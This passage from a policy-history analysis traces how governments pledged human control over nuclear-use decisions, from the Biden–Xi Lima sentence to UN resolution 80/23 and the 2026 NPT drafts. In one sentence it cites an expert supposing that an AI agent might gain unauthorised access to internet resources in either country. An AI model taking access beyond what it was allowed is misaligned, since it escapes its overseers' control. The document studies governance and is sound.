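| White House | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| Chinese foreign ministry | The same words, with "Presidents" for "leaders" | Yes |
| Chinese commerce ministry's English report | They "stressed the need" to maintain it | No |
| Xinhua, in Chinese | The decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control | No |

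The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry reported the presidents' affirmation in identical words, which suggests that officials had agreed on the text beforehand. The Chinese sentence in Xinhua's report is slightly ambiguous, because it could also mean that the presidents maintain an existing decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The foreign ministry's English version rules out that reading.

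In Lima, the presidents affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The P3 wording, which governments had repeated in Seoul two months earlier, also covers the critical actions before and after that decision. The software in the earlier example of the six-minute decision would therefore satisfy the Lima sentence, even if it also passed the president's order to missile crews, but a state would have trouble reconciling its use with the Seoul text.

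The form is also weaker, since the P3 promised to maintain control, while Biden and Xi affirmed "the need" to maintain it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described it more strongly on PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, saying the two presidents had agreed "as a matter of policy" that neither country would ever hand the decision to an AI.

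The Lima sentence is more clearly about AI than the P3's. The P3 paper never mentions AI, but both governments put the Lima sentence in the part of their accounts on AI, directly after mentioning the need to make AI systems safer.

### The negotiation

The idea came from Washington, where in 2021 the US commission on AI had urged an approach to China. In his June 2023 speech, Sullivan went beyond the P5. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he said the White House would seek a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human.

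The first attempt to reach an agreement with China failed. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported from unnamed sources that they were set to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Outside experts also expected progress. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that any agreement with the Chinese would be "low-hanging fruit". The presidents agreed to talks on AI but not to the nuclear pledge. According to a New York Times report cited by Lawfare, they also did not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command. Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

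Lawfare's essay suggests that Beijing may have seen little value in the American offer because the United States had already made the promise alone and had nothing new to concede. Another possible explanation in the essay is "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. If that was the difficulty, China might have found the same idea easier to accept from a third party, such as a research institute.

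The official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire, who had led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, was more generous. He thought the session produced no significant results, but that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Each remembered the meeting in a way that supported his own argument, McGuire's for tighter export controls and Sullivan's for more diplomacy. Neither wrote that the delegates discussed nuclear command.

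Other channels mattered more. Sullivan said in Beijing in August 2024 that he and Wang had met four times since May 2023, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). American officials were also pressing China in public, as Paul Dean of the State Department had done in May 2024. They had little success on nuclear arms control more broadly. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint described months of American pressure on Beijing to drop its long resistance to such talks, which had briefly resumed in November 2023 and then stalled.

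China then declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint in September. Ten weeks later in Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing's position had changed. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he replied that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. Asked again whether it had changed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

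Sullivan has since said that the negotiation took "nearly a year", in the PBS interview, and more than a year, in his 2026 essay. The shorter figure fits if he was counting from the Woodside summit, and the longer one could include the preparations for it. He said the Chinese resisted because they were "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow.

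### Why China agreed

The Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting don't explain why Beijing accepted the sentence. Beijing probably had no objection to the principle. The ELN's review of Chinese writing had shown that Beijing had said since 2021 that humans should always control military AI, and that Chinese experts widely thought a person should make the final nuclear decision. If Sullivan is right, the obstacles were distrust of the United States and loyalty to Russia. Research on how AI might misread a radar signal would have done little to reduce either.

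The narrower wording may have helped win China's agreement. China declined a text that covered "informing and executing" and then accepted one limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which left room for AI in the supporting role that Chinese experts favoured. But China could have had other reasons for declining the Seoul text, such as its origins in an American-led campaign, and no official on either side has said that the negotiators narrowed the wording to satisfy Beijing.

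McGuire thought the sentence sensible and important, but he also explained why the two governments could agree on it. Nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", he wrote, because there is no other military capability where both would willingly give up the advantages of AI. On his reading, the two presidents renounced something neither wanted. Sullivan disputes that this made agreement easy, and writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". The two views are compatible if neither side had to give up much but the politics were still difficult.

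The American motive was also largely diplomatic. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to an AI. He was worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. The White House's wish for a first agreement with China would have been a reason to pursue the sentence whatever SIPRI or the ELN had published.

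### The unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts were meeting outside government in the same years. Sullivan wrote that leading thinkers from both countries had taken part in track 2 talks, which usually involve universities, business leaders and civil society groups. He called the talks valuable and wanted them to continue, but thought there was no substitute for direct contact between governments. He did not name any organisation or credit the talks with the Lima sentence.

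The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held one such dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* says the dialogue has helped inform official discussions. Because it began five years before the Lima meeting and brought Americans together with a leading Chinese university, it was better placed than either European institute to pass ideas between Washington and Beijing. The article does not report that it passed on the idea of human control over nuclear weapons.

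By 2026 the experts were also taking ideas from the governments. That September, two participants in the dialogue published proposals based on the Lima principle in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed forbidding AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Neither government had endorsed these proposals.

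Sullivan's essay, McGuire's essay and both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting do not mention SIPRI or the ELN. The Straits Times mentions SIPRI only because Lora Saalman, a SIPRI associate senior fellow, wrote in February 2026 that the Lima sentence was an important point of convergence, even as both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems. It presents her as a commentator on the agreement, not as a participant in the talks.

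Both institutes had access to Chinese experts. SIPRI held a workshop in China during its 2018–2020 project, and Saalman co-wrote the resulting report. SIPRI staff later wrote the ELN's review of Chinese thinking, and Chinese experts joined the ELN's workshop on the P5. None of this shows contact with the Chinese diplomats who dealt with Washington. An idea from a workshop would have had to pass from a Chinese scholar to the foreign ministry and then to the small circle around Wang Yi. This is possible, since Chinese scholars advise their government, but there is no record of it.

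The 2024 wording is slightly stronger evidence of SIPRI's influence than the 2022 wording. The chart of possible measures in SIPRI's June 2020 report lists a commitment to "maintain human control over nuclear launch decision", which is closer to the Lima sentence than to anything in the P3 paper. The ELN's 2023 proposal for a joint P5 promise was also limited to the decision. But negotiators could have arrived at the same phrase by cutting the P3 text down to something China would accept, and Sullivan had been speaking in those terms since 2023.

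The strongest argument for the institutes' influence is that they could have acted as third parties. If Beijing disliked the idea because it was American, a Swedish institute with Chinese co-authors could have made it seem less American. This argument fits SIPRI better than the ELN, whose 2023 study the US State Department had paid for. But the proposal still reached China from Washington, and China refused it for at least a year after both institutes had published theirs. Parallel advocacy explains the Lima sentence better than influence does, although a full account from the Chinese side could change that.

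### What followed, to the end of 2026

Sullivan said in Lima that the incoming Trump administration had given him no assurance that it would keep to the agreement. Congress soon put a related principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states as US policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The section does not ban any system. "Positive" is an established term in American nuclear forces, and the P3 had used it in 2022 when they referred to keeping weapons under "persistent positive control". Section 1638 therefore looks like the product of people who already worked on nuclear command.

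China next addressed the subject in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the paper calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional weapons, but vaguer because it does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is closer to Beijing's position papers of 2021 and 2022 than to the Lima sentence.

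| Text | Information before the decision | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lima sentence, November 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638 | Not covered | Assumes the president decides | Covered |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

AI is most likely to be used in producing the information that reaches a leader, and after Seoul none of these texts clearly limited that use. Su and colleagues argued in March 2025 that governments should go beyond "human in the loop", work out exactly how much human control they require, and set red lines for the amount and type of AI in nuclear systems. They also warned that AI in conventional forces could threaten nuclear stability, for example by helping to find and target mobile missile launchers,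 a risk that a promise about the nuclear decision does not address. None of the American or Chinese texts of the following year and a half adopted their advice.

President Trump and Xi returned to AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the American and Chinese accounts. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese account said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, and that AI "must be kept under human control". The arrangements cannot be enforced or verified. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Mishra had co-written the ELN's workshop summary in 2021 and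 had since moved to an American institute.

Neither government mentioned nuclear command when describing the dialogue. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Sisson raised the nuclear case herself, saying that both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, but Bessent's account of their agreement concerned military decisions in general, so the Lima sentence remains the only one the two countries have agreed on nuclear use.

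## Military AI in the UN General Assembly, 2024 to 2026

Governments with nuclear weapons wrote the pledges of 2022 and 2024, so they could choose words that suited them. In the UN General Assembly, states without nuclear weapons have a large majority. In 2025 a group of them, led by Mexico, won a vote on human control of nuclear command systems by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and France, Britain and the United States, which had written the P3 pledge, voted against. SIPRI had published two papers on AI and nuclear risk in the months before Mexico began consulting other governments, so its research could have reached the drafters in time.

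### The first resolution on military AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Until then, governments had discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN, such as the REAIM summits. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system and encouraged states to address both the opportunities and the challenges of military AI.

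The resolution built on the outcome of the Seoul summit but seems to have left out its sentence on nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues compared what the two texts required of humans. For the Seoul Blueprint they listed control over nuclear weapon decisions, and for the resolution only human judgment and control over the use of force. Something similar happened in 2023, when officials removed the nuclear clause from the American declaration before inviting other governments to join.

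The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. UNODA describes the report, A/80/78, as a survey of the opportunities and challenges of military AI apart from lethal autonomous weapons. Its annex contains the views of member states, international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. Research institutes therefore had an official way to contribute to the debate that they had lacked before the pledges of 2022, because delegations would receive their submissions together with those of governments. However, a submission would show only that delegations could have read an institute's argument.

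Pakistan supported human control over nuclear decisions in its reply, which the Arms Control Association counts among official statements on the principle. Pakistan had already taken this position when it endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which includes a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons.

Secretary-General António Guterres also addressed the nuclear question. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions. By then Mexico had been working on a nuclear text for about two months.

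### What resolution 80/23 demands

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is two pages long and has four operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly:

- demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated;
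- urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this principle and put it into practice, and that rule out systems starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves;
- called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings;
- put the subject on the agenda of its next session, the 81st, in autumn 2026.

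The Assembly's demand is wider than any earlier pledge because it covers the systems themselves, not only the decision or the critical steps around it. A government can keep the P3 promise by placing people at the steps it regards as critical. The Assembly left out the word "critical", so its demand doesn't let governments choose the steps.

But the Assembly did not adopt the prohibition on AI in nuclear command that the House of Lords committee had wanted two years earlier, and it did not define "control" or "oversight". In the earlier example of the six-minute decision, the software would not start a decision by itself, because the president still has to approve its recommendation. Without those definitions, it is unclear whether a president who approves the only option on the screen has control and oversight of the system.

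If the second paragraph uses "nuclear-weapon States" as the NPT does, it addresses only the P5. The preamble attributes the Lima affirmation to China and the United States, and the 2022 sentence to France and Britain. On a strict reading, only Russia among the five had yet to affirm the principle. But the Assembly also asked for policies to put the principle into practice, and the short sentences quoted in the preamble do not do that.

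The quotation from 2022 is odd because it omits the United States, which is therefore credited only with the narrower promise made in Lima. It also stops at "sovereign decisions", leaving out the words that specify decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither change helps to identify an outside source, but both show that the drafters worked from government texts, since the only human-control pledges they quoted came from the P3 and the two presidents.

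### The sponsors and their reasons

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft on 16 October 2025. The catalogue entry for the draft, the UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten more sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. The sixteen do not include Sweden, which funds SIPRI, or Germany, Britain and Norway, whose foreign ministries fund the ELN. If either institute influenced the sponsors, it did not do so through the governments with which it has the closest ties.

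Mexico introduced the draft in the First Committee on 30 October. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate said that many forums had raised concerns about AI in nuclear command, and mentioned the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) and individual member states. Consultations had begun in July, and the draft reflected the proposals that other delegations had made since then. The delegate told them, "This is your text," and did not name any research institute.

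Several of the sponsors worked on nuclear disarmament every year and had their own experts. At the same session, Austria was the lead sponsor of a text on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati introduced one on help for victims of nuclear use and testing. Mexico told the committee that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was the most important recent advance in nuclear disarmament. These governments wanted limits on nuclear forces regardless of any study of machine learning, although such studies could have given them a new argument.

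Their priorities show in the opening of the resolution, where the Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, and adds that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. Mexico repeated both ideas in its speech. This is the language of disarmament diplomacy, and disarmament campaigns start from the same point. The lead article in Acheson (2025), *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter from the campaign Reaching Critical Will, contrasts building bunkers with building peace through disarmament. SIPRI's researchers instead approached AI in nuclear forces mainly as a problem of governance and risk that states could work on while keeping their weapons.

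The Red Cross made a different argument, quoted by Su and colleagues, that nuclear weapons could hardly ever comply with international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians in war. The Assembly did not mention humanitarian law or the UN's own research institute in Geneva in resolution 80/23. The only footnote cites another Assembly resolution, the source of a 1978 passage in which states agreed to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. Since the drafters did not cite any research, the lack of references to SIPRI and the ELN is weak evidence against their influence.

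The list of technical dangers in the preamble is better evidence of influence, because disarmament diplomats are less likely to have written it unaided. The Assembly was concerned that AI could distort the information leaders act on and shorten the time they have to respond. It also listed malfunction, intrusion, biases and "hallucinations", meaning false outputs that a system presents as fact. In the ELN's 2023 study, Saltini had warned of false but confident statements, and SIPRI warned of hallucinations in June 2025.

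Many others besides SIPRI and the ELN had described these dangers. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, describes much the same ones. Its links include work by the American non-profits the Federation of American Scientists, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Security and Technology, but nothing by SIPRI or the ELN. The Institute for Security and Technology used the phrase "AI–NC3 integration", which resembles the title of the resolution, in the title of a paper it published in February 2023, nine months before the ELN's main study.

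One phrase in the preamble suggests a source other than the two institutes. "Automation bias" usually means people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, and SIPRI used it for a weakness in human operators. In the resolution, "cognitive and automation biases" affect the training data and the design of the algorithm. A drafter working closely from SIPRI's paper would probably not have made this mistake. It seems more likely to have happened because several delegations added terms to a shared text over three months, which is how Mexico described the process.

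### The vote

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but the committee's chair had announced on 30 October that voting on nuclear texts would take place the next day. The full Assembly voted on 1 December. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that vote and one on a follow-up to the general resolution on military AI. The table lists both alongside the committee's 2024 vote. Mennesson and Harjani identify the three nuclear-armed states that abstained on the NC3 text.

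| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia | None |
| Military AI, General Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| AI in NC3 (resolution 80/23), General Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China, India, Pakistan |

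Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against resolution 80/23.

The NC3 text received 118 votes in favour, and the Assembly's annual text on the prohibition treaty received 119 on the same day. Only 9 states voted against the NC3 text, compared with 45 against the treaty text, while 44 abstained, compared with 12. Many governments that reject the prohibition treaty probably chose to abstain on AI in nuclear command. Mexico therefore avoided much of the usual opposition without winning many new supporters.

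### Why the authors of the 2022 pledge voted against

The votes of France, Britain and the United States seem to contradict their own pledge. Mennesson and Harjani report that the three governments could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. They drew on Acheson's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* (2025), so the explanation comes through a campaign that wants nuclear weapons abolished. It is still believable, because the resolution acknowledges no use of AI that might make warning or communications safer. The only benefits it mentions are for disarmament, where the Assembly thought AI could help verify that states were giving up their weapons.

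The objection also fits what the three governments had said before. The British government argued in its June 2022 strategy that AI could reduce the risk of miscalculation, and American officials were interested in AI that helps leaders process information. A text that mentions only the dangers would make any use of AI in NC3 look suspect, even if people still carried out every critical step.

But the missing benefits cannot be the whole explanation, because Australia made nearly the same complaint and voted in favour. Its delegate told the committee that the text "would have benefited from more balance" and that Australia regarded AI as neither inherently good nor bad. Australia supported the resolution because it sent an "important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Australia has no nuclear weapons, so the signal would apply to other countries' forces.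 An unbalanced preamble would be easier for Australia to overlook than for a government whose own command system the text covered.

The form of the demand probably mattered too. The P3 had volunteered their promise in a paper on responsible behaviour, qualified mainly by the word "critical". In resolution 80/23, other states set the standard, removed the qualification and asked for published policies on systems that all three governments keep secret. The Assembly asked only for voluntary reports "without prejudice to national security", and its resolutions of this kind are not binding. Mennesson and Harjani argue that even a non-binding text can create expectations about how nuclear-armed states should behave, and that those states wanted to guard against this. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two researchers at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, similarly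 explains the opposition as a wish to avoid future constraints.

Disarmament language is a less likely reason. The resolution has more of it and puts it first, but in Seoul in 2024 the three governments had endorsed a sentence that ended with a reference to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

The United States also objected to UN rules on military AI in general, whereas France and Britain seem to have objected only to this set of rules for nuclear command. The United States voted for the general resolution on military AI in 2024, under President Biden, and against its successor in 2025, under President Trump. Klare quotes the American delegation's explanation that the new text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. France and Britain neither opposed that text nor abstained on it.

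The three governments voted against the resolution without withdrawing their pledge. They preferred the sentence they had written to a broader one written by others. That preference would also have limited what SIPRI or the ELN could achieve with advice that went beyond the existing sentence.

### Russia, China and Pakistan

Russia's delegate explained its vote to the committee on 30 October, saying that states should not discuss AI in nuclear forces separately from strategic stability as a whole, and that the discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the initiative premature, arguing that until states agreed on what AI and human control meant, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

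China abstained, although it had joined Biden a year earlier in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the sponsors had quoted that affirmation approvingly. Mennesson and Harjani consider its reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan abstained because it thought the resolution missed risks that arise outside NC3 and the sponsors had overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

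### SIPRI's papers of 2025

SIPRI published its two papers in March and June 2025. Mexico began its consultations on resolution 80/23 in July, so both papers came out early enough to have influenced the resolution.

In the March paper, funded by the German foreign ministry, Su and colleagues asked how far existing rules on military AI could apply to nuclear weapons. Previous efforts had centred on keeping a "human in the loop", which Su and colleagues thought was too vague. The Seoul Blueprint did not explain what "human control and involvement" required. Nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorise a launch and how much they reveal about the process, so a definition that suited one might not suit another. Even with an agreed definition, operators may rely too much on a system or trust it too little. If the system is assessing an incoming attack, either mistake could affect whether a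 leader orders a nuclear response.

They then found that many of the measures governments had already proposed for military AI would be hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Operator training transfers easily, but shared safety testing is harder because the NPT limits what nuclear-armed states may reveal to others about their weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets common safety standards for civilian nuclear plants, but inspectors usually look for physical evidence, which software does not provide. Audits of training data would have to stay inside each country, or at most within close partnerships such as the one between Britain and the United States.

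Su and colleagues saw a more promising model in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which about 30 countries with and without nuclear weapons work on how to verify disarmament without exposing secrets. Their call for red lines on advanced AI in nuclear forces was also more specific than anything the Assembly adopted in December. The resolution's only red line, against systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, was already implicit in every pledge since 2022.

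The June paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by SIPRI researchers Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, focused less on the pledges. They counted just over half of the nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised human control, then argued that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even when it was not used in nuclear systems. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the paper.

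Their argument depends on "entanglement", the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a country used AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a shared satellite, its opponent could conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack and respond accordingly, even if the attacker intended only to blind its conventional forces. A human-control pledge would not have prevented this escalation, because humans would have made every decision.

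Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrated on two uses of AI. The first was decision-support systems, whose opaque recommendations could push commanders towards acting and leave them less time to think. The second was autonomy in conventional weapons that could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, a danger similar to the one RAND's researchers described in 2018. Neither use appears in resolution 80/23.

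In the opening notes to the two papers, the researchers credit the funders but name no official they consulted. SIPRI's workshops and side events in 2025 gave its researchers chances to meet diplomats around the time Mexico was collecting proposals. But the surviving record of the drafting is Mexico's speech, in which Mexico attributed the proposals to delegations.

### Where the debate matched the research

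The closest matches with SIPRI's papers are in the objections to the resolution.

| Point made in the debate | Who made it | Match in SIPRI's papers of 2025 | Earlier or other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States have no shared definition of AI or human control | Russia | March: no common vocabulary, and inconsistent interpretations of military AI | Shakirov's call for a glossary in the ELN's Russian review, 2023 |
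| Nuclear-armed states manage command differently and disclose different amounts | Pakistan | March: national models and transparency vary | Pakistan's own experience of keeping its procedures secret |
| AI outside NC3 also creates nuclear risks | Pakistan | June: the paper's main subject | Geist and Lohn's RAND study, 2018 |
| AI can mislead leaders and leave them less time | The Assembly | June: hallucinations and compressed decisions | The American organisations cited by Mennesson and Harjani |

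Russia's objection, the lack of definitions, has the longest history in the institutes' work. Shakirov raised the problem in 2023, and Su and colleagues found it among states in 2025. They saw it as a reason to start talks on what human control should mean, but Russia gave it as a reason to vote against a text that called for such talks. According to Sullivan's account of the Lima negotiations, Russia had resisted similar language before SIPRI's paper appeared, so the definitional argument gave it a respectable reason for a position it already held.

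Pakistan's two points are the more interesting match because they are more specific. Both appear in SIPRI's papers of the same year, and Pakistani experts had contributed to SIPRI's project of 2018 to 2020. But Pakistan had reason to worry about AI in conventional forces without SIPRI, because its rival India's forces are larger. Chernavskikh and Palayer noted that the short distance between the two countries leaves little time to judge a possible attack.

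If SIPRI did influence Russia or Pakistan here, its research helped them explain why they would not support a broader commitment, even though SIPRI wanted governments to go further. The argument that "human in the loop" is too vague carries this risk, because a government can use it either to make a more precise promise or to avoid promising anything.

### The 81st session

The Assembly's 2025 decision put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for autumn 2026. SIPRI was well placed to contribute. SIPRI (2026) reported that its staff helped organise three side events in New York that October, each with a government's UN mission.

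| Date | Co-host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Sweden | Military AI and the risk of nuclear escalation |
| 15 October | Netherlands | Outer space and nuclear weapons |
| 19 October | Germany | The military AI industry and humanitarian law |

The event of 14 October is the clearest documented link between either institute and the UN debate. Andreas Tuvesson of the Swedish foreign ministry opened it, and Wilfred Wan of SIPRI chaired the discussion. Chernavskikh spoke alongside Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign and research group, and Chris King, head of the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. They discussed which military uses of AI would matter most for escalation and whether the risks required new measures or changes to existing ones.

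The side event covered the same subject as SIPRI's June 2025 paper. SIPRI's report of the event does not mention human-control pledges or any government's response to the discussion. Institutes usually use side events to offer ideas that delegates may use later, so the lack of an immediate result is unsurprising. Sweden's role is harder to interpret. Its foreign ministry helped SIPRI reach an audience at the UN, but Sweden has no nuclear weapons to make pledges about and had not been among the listed sponsors of resolution 80/23.

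It is unclear whether Mexico and its partners submitted a second resolution on AI in NC3 in 2026. An agenda item allows states to submit a text but does not require it, and reports of the committee's debate and voting that October do not mention one. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) covers the committee's vote on Japan's annual text, which passed on 27 October with 150 states in favour, 7 against and 25 abstaining, but does not refer to AI. Without a second vote, there is no test of whether a year of discussion and research changed any nuclear-armed state's position.

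India stated its position on 19 October, when Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that, for India, "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". News India Times described this as support for "human-in-the-loop" control, but the words it quoted from Tewari do not include that phrase and, like the Lima sentence, concern only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saying that humans "should" decide is also slightly weaker than promising that they will.

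India's position had changed over the previous year. In October 2025 it sent the First Committee a framework for "Trustworthy AI" that covered reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. It added that human judgment and oversight were essential when armed forces used AI. The Observer Research Foundation's summary of that submission mentions no promise about nuclear use. India made the promise at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, two months after the Assembly urged other states to make explicit declarations like the one in Lima.

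The timing is consistent with the resolution having prompted India's pledge, although India had abstained on it. India also had reasons of its own. It had long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which reduces the pressure to act on an unconfirmed warning. The Observer Research Foundation saw little sign that India would automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders keep firm control of the weapons and India's military AI industry is still young. Both of its nuclear-armed neighbours had already accepted the principle in some form, Pakistan in Seoul and China in Lima, so India could join them without giving up much. SIPRI's side event could not have influenced India's pledge, because it took place eight months later.

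On this evidence, the institutes did more to shape how people discussed AI and nuclear weapons than to change what governments promised. In 2023, Fayet found French deterrence officials largely uninterested in AI. Two years later, the Assembly was debating command systems, hallucinations and the meaning of human control, and nuclear-armed states were explaining their votes in similar terms. SIPRI and the ELN helped make those terms familiar, but so did American institutes, campaigners and the governments of the Non-Aligned Movement, and there is no way to separate their contributions. Governments' commitments changed much less. India's new promise and the text the Assembly adopted both follow wording that governments had already agreed on, and neither includes Saltini's moratorium or SIPRI's more precise definition of control.

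The one definite trace of the ELN in this debate is a table by Saltini, which Observer Research Foundation researchers reproduced in their commentary on resolution 80/23. The table compares how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in early warning, command and targeting. The researchers used it to argue that all three countries saw AI mainly as a support for decision-makers. An Indian reader of the commentary would have learned about the subject partly through the ELN's research, but the commentary appeared on 8 April 2026, about two months after India had made its pledge.

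## The treaty conferences of 2026

The General Assembly decides by vote, so it could adopt resolution 80/23 over the objections of nuclear-armed states. The NPT Review Conference works by consensus, so a sentence on human control there needed the support of all five nuclear-weapon states and of the countries that wanted more from them. The ELN had proposed a joint P5 promise in 2023, and SIPRI's researchers had asked governments to go beyond general statements. The eleventh conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the best chance so far to turn the separate pledges into one agreed text. At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the UN's view that humanity must never give up control of nuclear weapons while they exist, according to the United Nations.

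### Human control in the drafts

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador, presided over the conference and issued five versions of its final document. He circulated the first, a 13-page "zero draft", in the second week. In 2022 delegates did not receive a comparable text until the last week.

| Version | Date | Wording on human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks such as the "entanglement of conventional and strategic forces" |
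| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Adds a reference to risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", with steps to reduce the risks of AI |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Nothing on human control; "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev. 4 | 22 May | The same general reference as in Rev. 3 |

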